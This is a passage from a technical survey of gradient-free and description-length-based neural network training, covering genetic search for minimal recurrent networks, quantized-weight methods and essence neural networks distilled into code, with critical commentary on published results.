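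All these models had first learned from huge amounts of text by backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using eight-bit whole numbers for every weight and no activation function except clipping. With 1,048,576 copies per step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 3.58 when trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. However, Sarkar and colleagues' model took about 180 times as much computing time, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which usually works better for Transformers. Evolution strategies work for adjusting trained models of up to 14 billion weights, but training even a small model from scratch still takes a lot of computing time. Even adjusting a model can take very long without many processors running in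 parallel, according to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026).

### Flipping weights with a few bits

Eight-bit weights have 256 possible values, too many to read as logical connectives. In *Gradient-Free Training of Quantized Neural Networks*, Cohen, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) reduced the weights to two bits, with values −1, 0 and 1. They prove that finding such weights can be hard even for one unit, since it is NP-complete to decide whether a threshold unit with weights of 1 and −1 can classify a set of examples correctly. The same problem is easy with real-valued weights.

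The proof turns logic puzzles into training examples. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes an example with inputs of 1 for x, 1 for y, −1 for z and 2 for one extra input. A weight of 1 means true and a weight of −1 means false. If the extra input's weight is 1, the weighted total is 2, plus 1 for every true part of the clause and minus 1 for every false part, so it is positive unless all three parts are false. Weights that fit every example therefore solve the puzzle, and no known method finds such weights quickly in all cases.

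Their training method is a heuristic:

1. Start with random weights, about 90 percent of them 0.
2. Run a batch of examples and record each weight's contribution to its unit's total.
3. Pass the output error back through the layers by multiplying it by the weights.
4. For each weight, count the examples in which its contribution has the wrong sign.
5. Select the weights with the highest counts, up to 75 percent of them at first and fewer as training goes on.
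6. Move each selected weight to the next whole number up or down, with a probability that grows with its count.

Step 3 is backpropagation without the slopes of the activation functions, although Cohen and colleagues call the method gradient-free. It resembles the straight-through estimator, which leaves out the slope of the rounding. The update rule as printed cannot be the one they ran, because it would never change a two-bit network. It moves a weight of 1 to 2 and a weight of −1 to −2, then clips both back to their old values, and it never moves a weight of 0.

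These are their results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Lower is better in the last column. The last two networks kept ordinary weights in their first and last layers.

| Bits per weight | Five-layer network, MNIST accuracy (%) | Vision transformer, MNIST accuracy (%) | Language model, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (backpropagation) | 98.7 | 99.5 | 1.57 |
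| 4 | 96.7 | 90.1 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 22.1 | 2.55 |

Four-bit weights barely reduced the language model's performance, but the networks did worst when their weights were limited to −1, 0 and 1, the values easiest to read as logic.

Researchers who train larger one-bit networks still rely on an approximate gradient. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) describes language models in which every weight is 1 or −1 multiplied by a fixed scale for its layer. A small counter for each weight adds up the changes computed with the straight-through estimator, and the weight flips when the counter passes a threshold. Training this way takes 3 to 9 bits of memory per weight, compared with 97 for the usual method.

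The straight-through estimator does not always work. In *Lngram* (2026), a memory module for language models, hard thresholds produce a few bits that select an entry in a table, and training with the estimator failed to converge. *Lngram* instead lists every possible combination of bits, compares the entries they select, and estimates the slope from the differences. This is practical only when there are few bits, because each additional bit doubles the number of combinations.

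### Layerwise Inequality-Sign Propagation

*Learning Dynamics of LISP* (Grigoryants and Hakobyan, ICML 2026) presents Layerwise Inequality-Sign Propagation, which trains networks without derivatives or random trials. The method treats training as a set of constraints on the network's outputs. It passes back how badly the network violates each one, and replaces the activation function's derivative at each unit with a yes-or-no indicator.

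For ReLU networks with the usual classification loss and no batch normalization (a common way of rescaling a layer's values), Grigoryants and Hakobyan prove that this method gives the same values as backpropagation almost everywhere. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the corner, so a yes-or-no indicator can replace it exactly.

In more than 3,000 runs on two standard sets of small photographs, the method was 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points less accurate than well-tuned backpropagation. When 40 percent of the training labels were wrong, it was 2.8 points more accurate. This advantage came from a step that rescales the signal for each example, and adding that step to ordinary backpropagation had the same effect.

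When the two methods are equivalent, they produce the same weights from the same starting point, so avoiding derivatives cannot by itself make a network easier to read.

### Why these methods do not favour rules

Using numerical gradients does not by itself make a network's rules tidier. A threshold unit with weights of 0.83 and 1.2 and a threshold of 1.6 computes "a and b", as does one with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. Neither makes any errors, so even an accurate estimate of the error's slope will not favour the tidier one. Numerical gradients let a designer add a penalty that has no derivative, such as the number of conditions in a rule, but the designer still has to choose the penalty and do the extra runs. Wu and colleagues found this impractical for their tree penalty and trained a stand-in for the penalty instead.

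Without such a penalty, evolution strategies may spread changes across more weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a comparison in which evolution strategies made larger changes to a language model than reinforcement learning did and altered a larger share of its weights.

Units become readable if the designer constrains training to keep them simple. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train threshold units whose inputs and outputs are 1 or −1. The squares of a unit's m weights must add up to m, and the weighted sum of its inputs must always be at least a margin μ away from zero. Any input that affects the output must have a weight of size at least μ, so if k inputs affect it, kμ² is at most m. A margin of $\sqrt{m/3}$ therefore allows no more than three such inputs. Each unit then either copies or negates one input or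 takes a majority vote of three, which becomes "and" or "or" if one of the three is a constant. This is guaranteed only if, during training, the unit receives every combination of the inputs that affect it.

Elser and Lal search for a network's weights without using gradients. They give every training example its own copy of the network and repeatedly adjust all the values until each unit obeys its constraints and all the copies share the same weights. In one test, the data came from random five-layer logic circuits that mapped 32 input bits to 32 output bits. With more than 256 examples, accuracy on new inputs appeared to be approaching 100 percent when the search stopped after a million steps. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent showed no sign of reaching 100 percent. However, the ordinary network also lacked the margin constraint that Elser and Lal used, so the comparison does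 not show that avoiding gradients helped.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing how readable networks are when trained with and without gradients. Its networks take the position of a pixel and output its colour, so each hidden unit's behaviour can also be shown as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. In the evolved network, units tended to stand for meaningful parts of the picture, and changing a weight tended to vary one feature coherently. In the network trained by gradient descent, the same information was scattered over many units and mixed with unrelated information.

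However, the networks differed in more than the use of gradients. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and their network started small and grew as they went along, whereas gradient descent trained a network of fixed design to reproduce one finished picture. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce tangled networks too. They judged the units by eye and did not extract rules. No published study seems to have trained the same network with and without gradients, extracted rules from both versions, and compared their length and fidelity.

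## Evolving the shortest network: minimum description length

A search that needs no gradient can minimise any score that a program can compute, including the number of bits needed to describe the network. Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, treats learning as compression. The best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with its help. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Geyer and colleagues used this principle to evolve recurrent networks small enough that the researchers could prove what several of them do on inputs of any length.

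### The score

For a network G and training data D, the score is

$$|G| + |D:G|$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and the second is the number needed to write down the data using the network's predictions. If the network assigns the next symbol a probability $p$, writing that symbol takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A symbol takes three bits at a probability of 1/8, one bit at 1/2, and none at 1.

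Suppose an extra connection takes 20 bits to encode. With 500 training strings, it lowers the score if it saves more than 0.04 bits per string on average. With 100 strings, it has to save more than 0.2 bits per string. A larger data set can therefore justify a larger network. Because both terms are in bits, the researchers don't have to choose a penalty strength λ, but they still have to choose how to encode networks.

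Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. The code for a whole number starts with one 1 for each of its binary digits, then has a 0 to mark the end of the count, then the digits themselves. The weight 2/5 becomes

- 1 for the plus sign
- 11010 for 2, which is 10 in binary
- 1110101 for 5, which is 101 in binary.

This makes 13 bits. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, contrast the weights 1/10 and 0.02234. The second is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes 57 bits. L1 and L2 penalise size, so they rank the two weights the other way round:

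| Weight | As a fraction | Bits | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.401 | 401/1000 | 41 | 0.401 | 0.161 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 57 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

The rest of the code lists the units and their activation functions, biases and connections. A linear activation adds no bits to the code; squaring adds 2; a ReLU, a sigmoid or rounding down adds 4; and a step function adds 8. These values reflect which functions the researchers consider simple.

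### A search by mutation

The table also shows why gradient descent cannot minimise this score. Moving a weight from 0.4 to either 0.401 or 0.399 lengthens its encoding from 13 bits to 41. With a step of 0.001, a central difference would give a slope of zero and a forward difference would give 28,000, and neither helps in choosing the next weight. Adding or removing a unit is a discrete change, so it has no slope to follow.

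Lan and colleagues use a plain genetic algorithm instead:

1. Create 250 separate populations, called islands, each with 500 random networks that have no hidden units.
2. Pick two networks at random from an island and compare their scores.
3. Copy the better one and mutate the copy.
4. Replace the worse one with the copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 500 such tournaments, which make up one generation, and run 25,000 generations.
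6. Every 1,000 generations or 30 minutes, whichever comes first, move two networks from island to island.

A mutation can add or remove a unit, a connection or a bias, change the numerator or denominator of a fraction, flip a sign, or swap an activation function. The algorithm does not combine two parents, as many genetic algorithms do. The islands keep an early successful network from taking over the whole population. A full run tries about three billion mutated networks.

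### Counting, brackets and addition

In most of the tasks, the network read a string from an artificial language one symbol at a time and predicted the next one. In the simplest language, aⁿbⁿ, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The largest n in the 500 training strings was 22, and the test used every n from 23 to 1,023.

For comparison, Lan and colleagues used gradient descent to train standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, combining three designs (Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs), four sizes and seven choices of penalty. They ran each configuration three times and picked the best network by its test results, which gave the standard networks an advantage.

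The table gives accuracy in percent. For the counting languages, accuracy covers only fully predictable symbols, such as the end of the string. For brackets, it is the share of steps at which the network gives every impossible symbol a probability below 0.005. The addition networks were trained on 100 or 400 pairs of numbers, and the networks for two kinds of brackets were trained on 20,000 strings.

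| Task | Evolved, smaller training set | Evolved, larger training set | Best standard network, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 96.5 | 100 | 99.8 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 68.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 98.9 | 100 | 98.9 |
| One kind of bracket | 69.9 | 100 | 10.8 |
| Two kinds of brackets | – | 99.3 | 89.0 |
| Binary addition | 100 | 100 | 79.4 |

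A network can score 99.8 percent on aⁿbⁿ and still get the end of every string wrong, because an average test string has about 524 predictable symbols, and nearly all of them are a b that follows another b. On each of the first four tasks, the best standard network's score is what it would get by missing every predictable change of letter, including the end. The evolved network could also have made a mistake in every string of aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ and still scored its 99.9 percent.

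### The network for aⁿbⁿ

The evolved network for aⁿbⁿ has one hidden unit, which works as a counter. It feeds its own value back to itself, adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The three output units give a value for each possible next symbol. To turn these into probabilities, the program sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by their sum. For the string aabb, the network goes through these states:

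| Symbol just read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for the end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

The output for the end of the string is a constant, too small to matter while another output is positive. When the others are all zero or negative, dividing by the sum gives the end of the string a probability of 1. The network can therefore recognise the end without a dedicated connection, which saves bits.

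The proof that this works for every length follows the same table. After n a's the counter stands at n, and after k b's it stands at n − k. The output for a depends only on whether the last symbol was a b, and the output for b only on whether the counter is above zero. All strings in the language therefore go through the same four situations, whatever n is, and Lan and colleagues check that the probabilities are right in each, to within one part in a million. In words, the network's rule is

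- after the start, expect an a
- after an a, expect another a with a probability of 70 percent and a b with 30 percent
- after a b, expect another b if there have been fewer b's than a's, and otherwise the end.

The 70 percent is exactly the probability the researchers used to generate the strings. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer that stores the counter as a 32-bit floating-point number would stop counting correctly at about 16.8 million.

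The addition network is just as easy to read. It receives two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting from the right. One unit adds the two digits and the carry, a second halves that total and rounds down to get the next carry, and the output is the total minus twice the new carry. For 3 + 1 (11 + 01 in binary), the first digits are 1 and 1, so the total is 2, the carry is 1 and the output is 0. The next digits are 1 and 0, and adding the carry again gives a total of 2, a carry of 1 and an output of 0. The last step has only the carry, so the output is 1, and the answer is 100, or 4. A proof by induction shows that the network is correct for numbers of any length. In 2022, Lan and colleagues knew of no other recurrent network with such a proof, though Anselmi and Papazov's group have since published their own.

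Some of the other proofs cover less. For one kind of bracket, the theorem shows only that the network never allows a closing bracket with nothing to close, or lets the string end while a bracket is open. The network's probability of opening another bracket should always be 30 percent, but with ten brackets open it is 11 percent. Such deep nesting is so rare in the training data that correcting the error would probably take more bits than it saves.

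### Where the search failed

With two kinds of brackets, the network needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, because counting doesn't record the order of the open brackets. After "( [", for example, "]" must come before ")". Lan and colleagues built such a network by hand to confirm that one existed. It stores the open brackets as a single whole number. For each new open bracket, it multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 if the bracket is round or 1 if it is square. The string "( [" gives 2 and then 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the next bracket to close is square.

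The hand-built network has 23 units, compared with 7 to 10 for the networks evolved on the earlier tasks. It also needs units that multiply their inputs and an activation function that gives the remainder after division by 3. Lan and colleagues added both to the search and doubled the number of islands, but the search still didn't find a working stack. Its best network scored 148,497 bits, versus 147,804 for the hand-built one.

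The score thus ranks the correct network higher, so the problem lies in the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a partial stack may score no better than no stack, in which case no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. More computation might not help. They propose letting a single mutation add a complete stack, which would help only where researchers already know what is missing.

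### Changing the score and keeping the search

The standard networks differed from the evolved ones in training method, activation functions and score. Rounding down makes addition much easier, for example, and none of the standard networks had a unit that does it. To isolate the effect of the score, Lan and colleagues repeated the search for aⁿbⁿ, changing only the score. Errors are in hundredths of a bit per symbol, and the lowest possible test error is 25.8.

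| What the search minimised | Training error | Test error | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the network only | 158.5 | 158.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits for the data only | 37.3 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| Bits for the data plus L2 | 37.5 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Bits for the data plus L1 | 37.6 | 55.3 | 6 | 23 |
| Bits for the data and the network | 38.1 | 25.8 | 1 | 7 |

The error is infinite if the network gives zero probability to even one symbol that occurs. The network with the lowest training error is also the largest, because it fitted chance patterns in the training strings. This is good evidence that the score matters, although it comes from one easy language.

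Abudy and colleagues took this further by putting a perfect network into the genetic search for each of several languages and testing which scores kept it. They repeated the test with the architecture fixed, so that the search could not improve the score by deleting units, and again with gradient descent. With L1, L2 or no penalty, training moved away from the perfect networks. Description length did better, but it also replaced the perfect network on two tasks, one using two kinds of brackets and the other a miniature version of English. On the English task, the replacement's test error was 2.0 percent above the lowest possible. Evidently, a shorter network can get a better score despite being wrong about something, if that thing is rare enough that the errors add few bits to the encoding of the training data.

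Starting from the answer tests only whether a good network is kept under a given score, so it doesn't show that a search can find one. This was reasonable, because otherwise the failure on two kinds of brackets could have been blamed on either the score or the search. However, Abudy and colleagues also supplied activation functions suited to each task, which made a very short perfect network available. With only standard units, the perfect network might need many more bits or might not exist. The searches used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks were tiny by practical standards.

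### A perfect LSTM that L1 would reject

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, made a similar comparison with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network whose gates control what its memory keeps. They set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it handles aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best of these was correct up to n = 72 but then accepted strings with one b missing, because its counter gradually lost value.

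The absolute values of the hand-set weights add up to about 2,480, and those of the best trained network to about 163. Many of the hand-set weights are 127 or 254, which hold the gates fully open or shut and so stop the leak. L1 and L2 penalise these large weights. Another network, trained without early stopping, had small weights and a slightly lower training error than the perfect hand-set network, 0.357 against 0.358. Weakening the L1 penalty would not help, because this faulty network has both the lower training error and the lower penalty.

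The perfect network has a shorter total description than the trained one, at 3,920 bits against 5,880. The data should take about 2,800 bits in both cases, which leaves roughly 1,100 bits for describing the perfect network and 3,100 for the trained one. Some of this difference comes from the method of measurement. The researchers converted each trained weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000, which takes nearly 29 bits per weight. Coarser rounding might have made the trained network's description much shorter without changing its answers.

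They also plotted each score around the perfect network by changing its weights in two random directions, and only description length was lowest at the perfect network. This is weak evidence, because the hand-set weights are mostly zeros and whole numbers, and almost any random change turns them into long fractions. A wrong network with equally simple weights would probably also be at the lowest point of its own plot.

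The strength of the penalty matters more for Abudy and colleagues' gradient-descent runs, which used only λ = 1. In the LSTM comparison, an L1 penalty of that strength was 2,480, while the error was 0.36 per symbol. Training with such a strong penalty would shrink the weights even if the predictions got worse. If the gradient runs added the penalty in the same way, their results with L1 and L2 are little evidence about milder penalties. The drift without any penalty is more informative, since it shows that fitting the training data was enough to spoil a correct network.

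### When small weights do mean short programs

The case against L1 and L2 depends on weights that can take very precise values, so that a small weight can hold a lot of information. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, rules this out by making every weight a multiple of some fixed δ. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited memory, Musat proves that

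$$\min_\theta \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

where θ is the list of weights, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the same function, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. With p = 1 the left side is the L1 penalty, and with p = 2 it is the L2 penalty. The logarithm arises because most of the information is in which weights are not zero, and stating the position of one such weight takes about log₂ K bits. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ.

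If the only weights allowed are −1, 0 and 1, the L1 and L2 penalties both count the connections. They may therefore be much better suited to the whole-number networks of Leandro and Rychlik than to ordinary ones. But the theorem concerns only the best possible network, and Musat does not address whether training would find it.

### Making the score differentiable

Counting the non-zero weights is a cruder measure than counting bits, because 1/10 and 0.02234 then cost the same. It is also easier to approximate with a smooth function. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, compare several ways of doing so. One replaces the count by

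$$\sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\beta|\theta_i|}\big)$$

With β = 10, the penalty is almost exactly 1 for a weight of 1, 0.63 for a weight of 0.1 and 0.095 for a weight of 0.01. Another method gives each weight w a probability γ of being kept and adds a term proportional to w²γ(1 − γ), which is zero only when the weight is zero or is certain to be kept (γ = 1) or dropped (γ = 0). Unlike earlier methods of this kind, it does not need sampling to work out the effect of randomly keeping or dropping weights.

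Barth and von Petersenn applied these methods to image classifiers and language models and removed many weights with little loss of accuracy. In a controlled test, larger networks trained on data from a small network with few connections needed fewer examples to imitate it when they had such a penalty. The methods work on much larger networks than genetic search can handle. However, the remaining weights are ordinary real numbers, so a person still couldn't read them the way they can read the counter in the aⁿbⁿ network.

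Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, stay closer to description length. They give a group of weights a shared set of typical values, which training can adjust, and a weight takes fewer bits to encode if it lies close to one of them. A network whose weights take only a few distinct values therefore has a short description. The measure is smooth, so gradient descent can minimise it. The researchers prove that, as the networks grow, the best score comes within a fixed number of bits of the shortest program's score.

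They tested this on parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. All the networks were Transformers, and all were right on every training string:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy beyond the training lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Error only | – | 56.4 |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4 |
| Set by hand to a correct solution | Description length | 870 | 100 |

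The hand-set network is over 3,000 times shorter, so its score is clearly better, but gradient descent from random weights comes nowhere near it. In a simpler test, Shaw and colleagues found a likely reason. The typical values merged into one broad cluster early on, and after that, moving any weight to a distinct value gained little. The genetic search failed in a similar way on two kinds of brackets, where the correct network also had a better score than the one the search found.

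Ollivier and Blier reported similar difficulties in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, where methods designed to minimise description length by gradient descent compressed data surprisingly badly. A much simpler procedure, which encodes the data in batches and predicts each batch with a network trained on all the earlier ones, did far better. The weights don't have to be sent, because the receiver can repeat the training. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits used while the network is still learning give an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained weights. This makes it possible to measure large networks, but it doesn't push training towards networks with shorter descriptions.

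### Better data instead of a better score

Ordinary gradient descent, with no penalty on description length, can also produce an exactly correct network. Papazov and colleagues used it to train a network for binary addition on 25 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits. The network made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 5,000 digits. They obtained similar results with GRUs, one of the designs that had failed Lan and colleagues' addition test.

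Their networks learned from step-by-step records, while Lan and colleagues' networks saw only the digits of the two numbers and of their sum. Papazov and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no learning method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Training on records of each step avoids this limit but requires a program that produces them. Minimizing description length is more useful when nobody has such a program, provided the network is small enough for the search to find.

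## Deep distilling: from a network built without gradients to computer code

In an essence neural network, a program computes each neuron's weights directly from groups of training examples. This avoids a search like Lan and colleagues' genetic search, which tried billions of networks and could still miss one with a better score. Blazek and Lin (2020) named these networks in *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* after Aristotle's account of essence, which defines a thing by the kind it belongs to and how it differs from others of that kind. Every neuron has a known purpose, and on some tasks the weights are so regular that a few lines of code can replace them. Deep distilling, a later method from the same laboratory, writes that code automatically.

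### Building the network

The construction has five steps:

1. Sort the training examples of each class into groups of similar examples.
2. For every two groups from different classes, create a first-layer neuron that separates them.
3. Remove the first-layer neurons that the next layer can do without.
4. For each group, create a second-layer neuron that uses the first layer's outputs to separate the group from those of other classes.
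5. For each class, create an output neuron that combines the neurons for its groups.

The weights come from linear support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two sets of examples. If each set has only one example, the boundary lies halfway between the two examples. The program can multiply all of a neuron's weights by a large number, so that the neuron's sigmoid output is practically 0 or 1, or 0.5 for an input exactly on the boundary. Blazek and Lin call a network of such neurons symbolic.

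Blazek and Lin set the hidden layers' separating boundaries without gradient descent, but they often used it to refine the output weights and to choose how steeply the second layer responds. VentureBeat's *How neural networks simulate symbolic reasoning* is therefore only partly right when it reports that essence networks don't use gradient descent. Finding the widest gap is also optimisation, although it is done separately for each neuron and doesn't require passing errors back through the layers.

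### A three-by-three example

Suppose a network has to tell horizontal from vertical lines in images of three by three pixels. Each of the six training images has one full row or column in white. A single neuron cannot tell the two kinds of line apart. Its weights would have to add up to more than the threshold in every row and less than the threshold in every column, but the three rows together contain the same weights as the three columns.

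Each image forms its own group, which gives nine pairs of a row and a column. The images of the top row and the left column share a white corner pixel and differ in four other pixels. The neuron for this pair therefore has weights of 1 on the top row's other two pixels and −1 on the left column's other two. It outputs 1 if the top row has more white pixels than the left column, 0 if the top row has fewer, and 0.5 if they have the same number.

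The second-layer neuron for the top row must separate the top-row image from the three column images. When the top row is white, it wins all three of its comparisons, and the other rows lose all six of theirs. When a column is white, every row loses to that column and beats the two empty columns. The widest gap comes from weights of 1 on the top row's three comparisons and −2 on the other six. The total is 3 for the top-row image and 2 − 2 × 4 = −6 for each column image, so the threshold is halfway between, at −1.5. The network outputs "horizontal" if more row neurons than column neurons are on.

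Now take an image that was not in the training set, in which only the left and middle pixels of the top row are white. The top row wins all its comparisons. The other two rows each tie with the empty right column and lose to the other two columns. The top row's total is 3 − 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, which is above −1.5, so its neuron is on. All the other second-layer neurons are off, and the answer is correct.

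### Small training sets and harder tests

Blazek and Lin built this network for 28-by-28-pixel images, using 56 training images. They also trained ordinary networks of the same size by gradient descent. The tests included short lines, diagonal lines whose width and height differed, and box outlines.

Another task was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The network received the distances between ten cities and a marker for the current one, and had to choose the next. In each of its 90 training examples, only one city was left to visit. The network was then tested on 5,000 maps with all ten cities at random positions. In a third task, the network had to choose which variable a decision tree should test next. The 20 training examples needed trees with only one test, while the 5,000 evaluation problems needed much deeper trees.

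| Task | Measure | Essence network | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lines | Errors (%) | 0 | 7.3 |
| Diagonal lines | Errors (%) | 0 | 31.7 |
| Box outlines | Errors (%) | 0 | 32.8 |
| Travelling salesman | Extra distance compared with always visiting the nearest city | 0.00 | 2.04 |
| Decision trees | Extra depth compared with CART | −0.001 | 0.794 |

The extra distance of 2.04 is large, since the cities lie in a square with sides of length 1. But the essence network only matches a simple rule of thumb. Always visiting the nearest city often gives a longer route than necessary, and CART, which picks the test that looks best at each step, doesn't always find the smallest tree. Finding the shortest route and finding the smallest tree are both NP-hard problems, and the network doesn't solve either optimally.

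Blazek and Lin tried gradient-trained networks with other layer widths, but none generalised perfectly. They also started gradient descent from the essence network's weights with some noise added. On the line task, gradient descent no longer produced a perfect network for diagonals once the noise exceeded 1 percent of the average weight, or for boxes once it exceeded 3 percent. A network of this shape can therefore have the right weights, but gradient descent found them only when it started very close to them.

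The rule that the essence network learned depends on how the network is built as well as on the training examples. In the salesman examples, the remaining city is always at distance 0 and the visited ones are marked with a distance of 10, so "go to any city closer than 5" fits as well as "go to the nearest". The network learned the second rule because its neurons compare one distance with another. Of 3,645 possible pairs of groups, 405 neurons remained after pruning. According to the published pseudocode, 360 of these compare two distances from the same city and 45 check which city is the current one. All three tasks in the table can be solved by comparing totals or distances, which suits this construction very well. The ordinary networks on the line task were also fully connected, so they had to learn separately about every position in the image. A convolutional network, which uses the same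 weights at every position, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Merging neurons into loops

The 28-by-28 network has about 660,000 weights and biases, but its 784 first-layer neurons all make the same kind of comparison. Blazek and Lin's pseudocode for the whole network has 13 lines, not counting the heading and comments. For the rows, the calculation amounts to this, where n is the width of the image:

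```
for each row r:
    for each column c:
        wins[r, c] = 1 if r has more white pixels than c,
                     0.5 if they have equally many, otherwise 0

for each row r:
    own    = sum of wins[r, c] over all columns c
    others = sum of all wins, minus own
    on[r]  = 1 if own - (n - 1) * others > threshold, otherwise 0
```

The code for the columns is the same with the comparison reversed, and a final condition compares the number of rows that are on with the number of columns that are on. The pseudocode as printed in 2020 would not run, because it contains an undefined variable and reads past the edge of the image.

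*Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024) automated this translation. The program compares the neurons' connection patterns with a long list of known patterns and groups neurons whose patterns are related. It chooses a loop to run over each group, writes the shared calculation once inside the loop in Python, and stores intermediate results in variables. It then runs the finished code on test examples.

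Lin stresses in *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks* that the method doesn't search through libraries of logical functions, which makes it flexible about the type and size of problem. However, the list of connection patterns serves a similar purpose. If the weights follow a pattern not on the list, the program may have to write out many neurons separately, which makes the code long.

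### In what sense the code is equivalent

Blazek and colleagues describe the code as equivalent to the network. This is true of a symbolic network whose neurons share exactly the same pattern, because a loop performs the same calculations as the separate neurons, so the code has 100 percent fidelity on every possible input. If the weights in a group differ slightly and the program treats them as equal, the equivalence needs checking, as it did when Towell and Shavlik averaged weights.

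The code can also run on inputs that are too large for the network, but its equivalence to the network does not guarantee correct answers on them. In the 28-by-28 network, the second-layer weights are 1 and −27. The pseudocode replaces 27 with n − 1, which is the right generalisation, as the weights of 1 and −2 in the three-by-three example confirm. But the 28-by-28 network alone does not determine whether 27 is n − 1 or a constant, and the two can give different answers on a 100-by-100 image. Justifying the choice requires building networks of several sizes or deriving the weights mathematically.

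Descriptions of the neurons can be misleading even when the code is exact. A comment in the pseudocode describes the second layer as checking whether each row "can be said to be present". In the three-by-three network, each row neuron does respond only to its own row among the training images. In the larger network, the same calculation gives a threshold of −9,814. A white stripe in row 5 gives the neuron for row 6 a total of −756, which is well above the threshold, so that neuron is on too. Any horizontal stripe turns on all 28 row neurons, rather than the one a reader would expect from the comment, because the construction separated each row from the columns but never from the other rows. The answer is still right because all the column neurons are off.

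### Automata, shapes and optimisation

Deep distilling has been applied to cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. In the simplest kind, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule set gives the next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rule sets. According to UT Southwestern's *UTSW team's new AI method may lead to 'automated scientists'* (2024), the method learned from examples of 16 rule sets and produced a single algorithm that was right for all 256.

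The 16 rule sets used as examples do not determine the other 240, so the input presumably included a description of the rule set. If so, the algorithm only has to look up the current three cells in a table of eight entries. Learning to use such a table from 16 examples is still impressive, but it differs from discovering an unknown rule from observations.

Ordinary networks can learn cellular automata too, though not always exactly. *Learning Graph Cellular Automata* (2021) cites work in which networks trained by gradient descent learned arbitrary binary rules, and a follow-up in which convolutional networks often failed to learn the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, exactly. In a harder test, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) hides the outcomes of some cell patterns throughout training, so the network can infer them only from their effects on later time steps.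 As the title indicates, transformers can succeed at this, so the failures of small gradient-trained networks in 2020 do not reflect a general limit.

For the line task, UT Southwestern reports that the distilled algorithm also handled zigzag and dotted lines, patterns of several lines, and shapes made of boxes. The optimisation task was MAX-SAT, where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy as many of a list of logical clauses as possible. Blazek and colleagues say that on ambiguous or intractable problems, the distilled rules resembled human-designed algorithms and performed as well or better. They also report success on arithmetic and problems orders of magnitude larger than the training examples. Where the true rules were known, the method recovered them exactly.

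### Clean examples and the choice of groups

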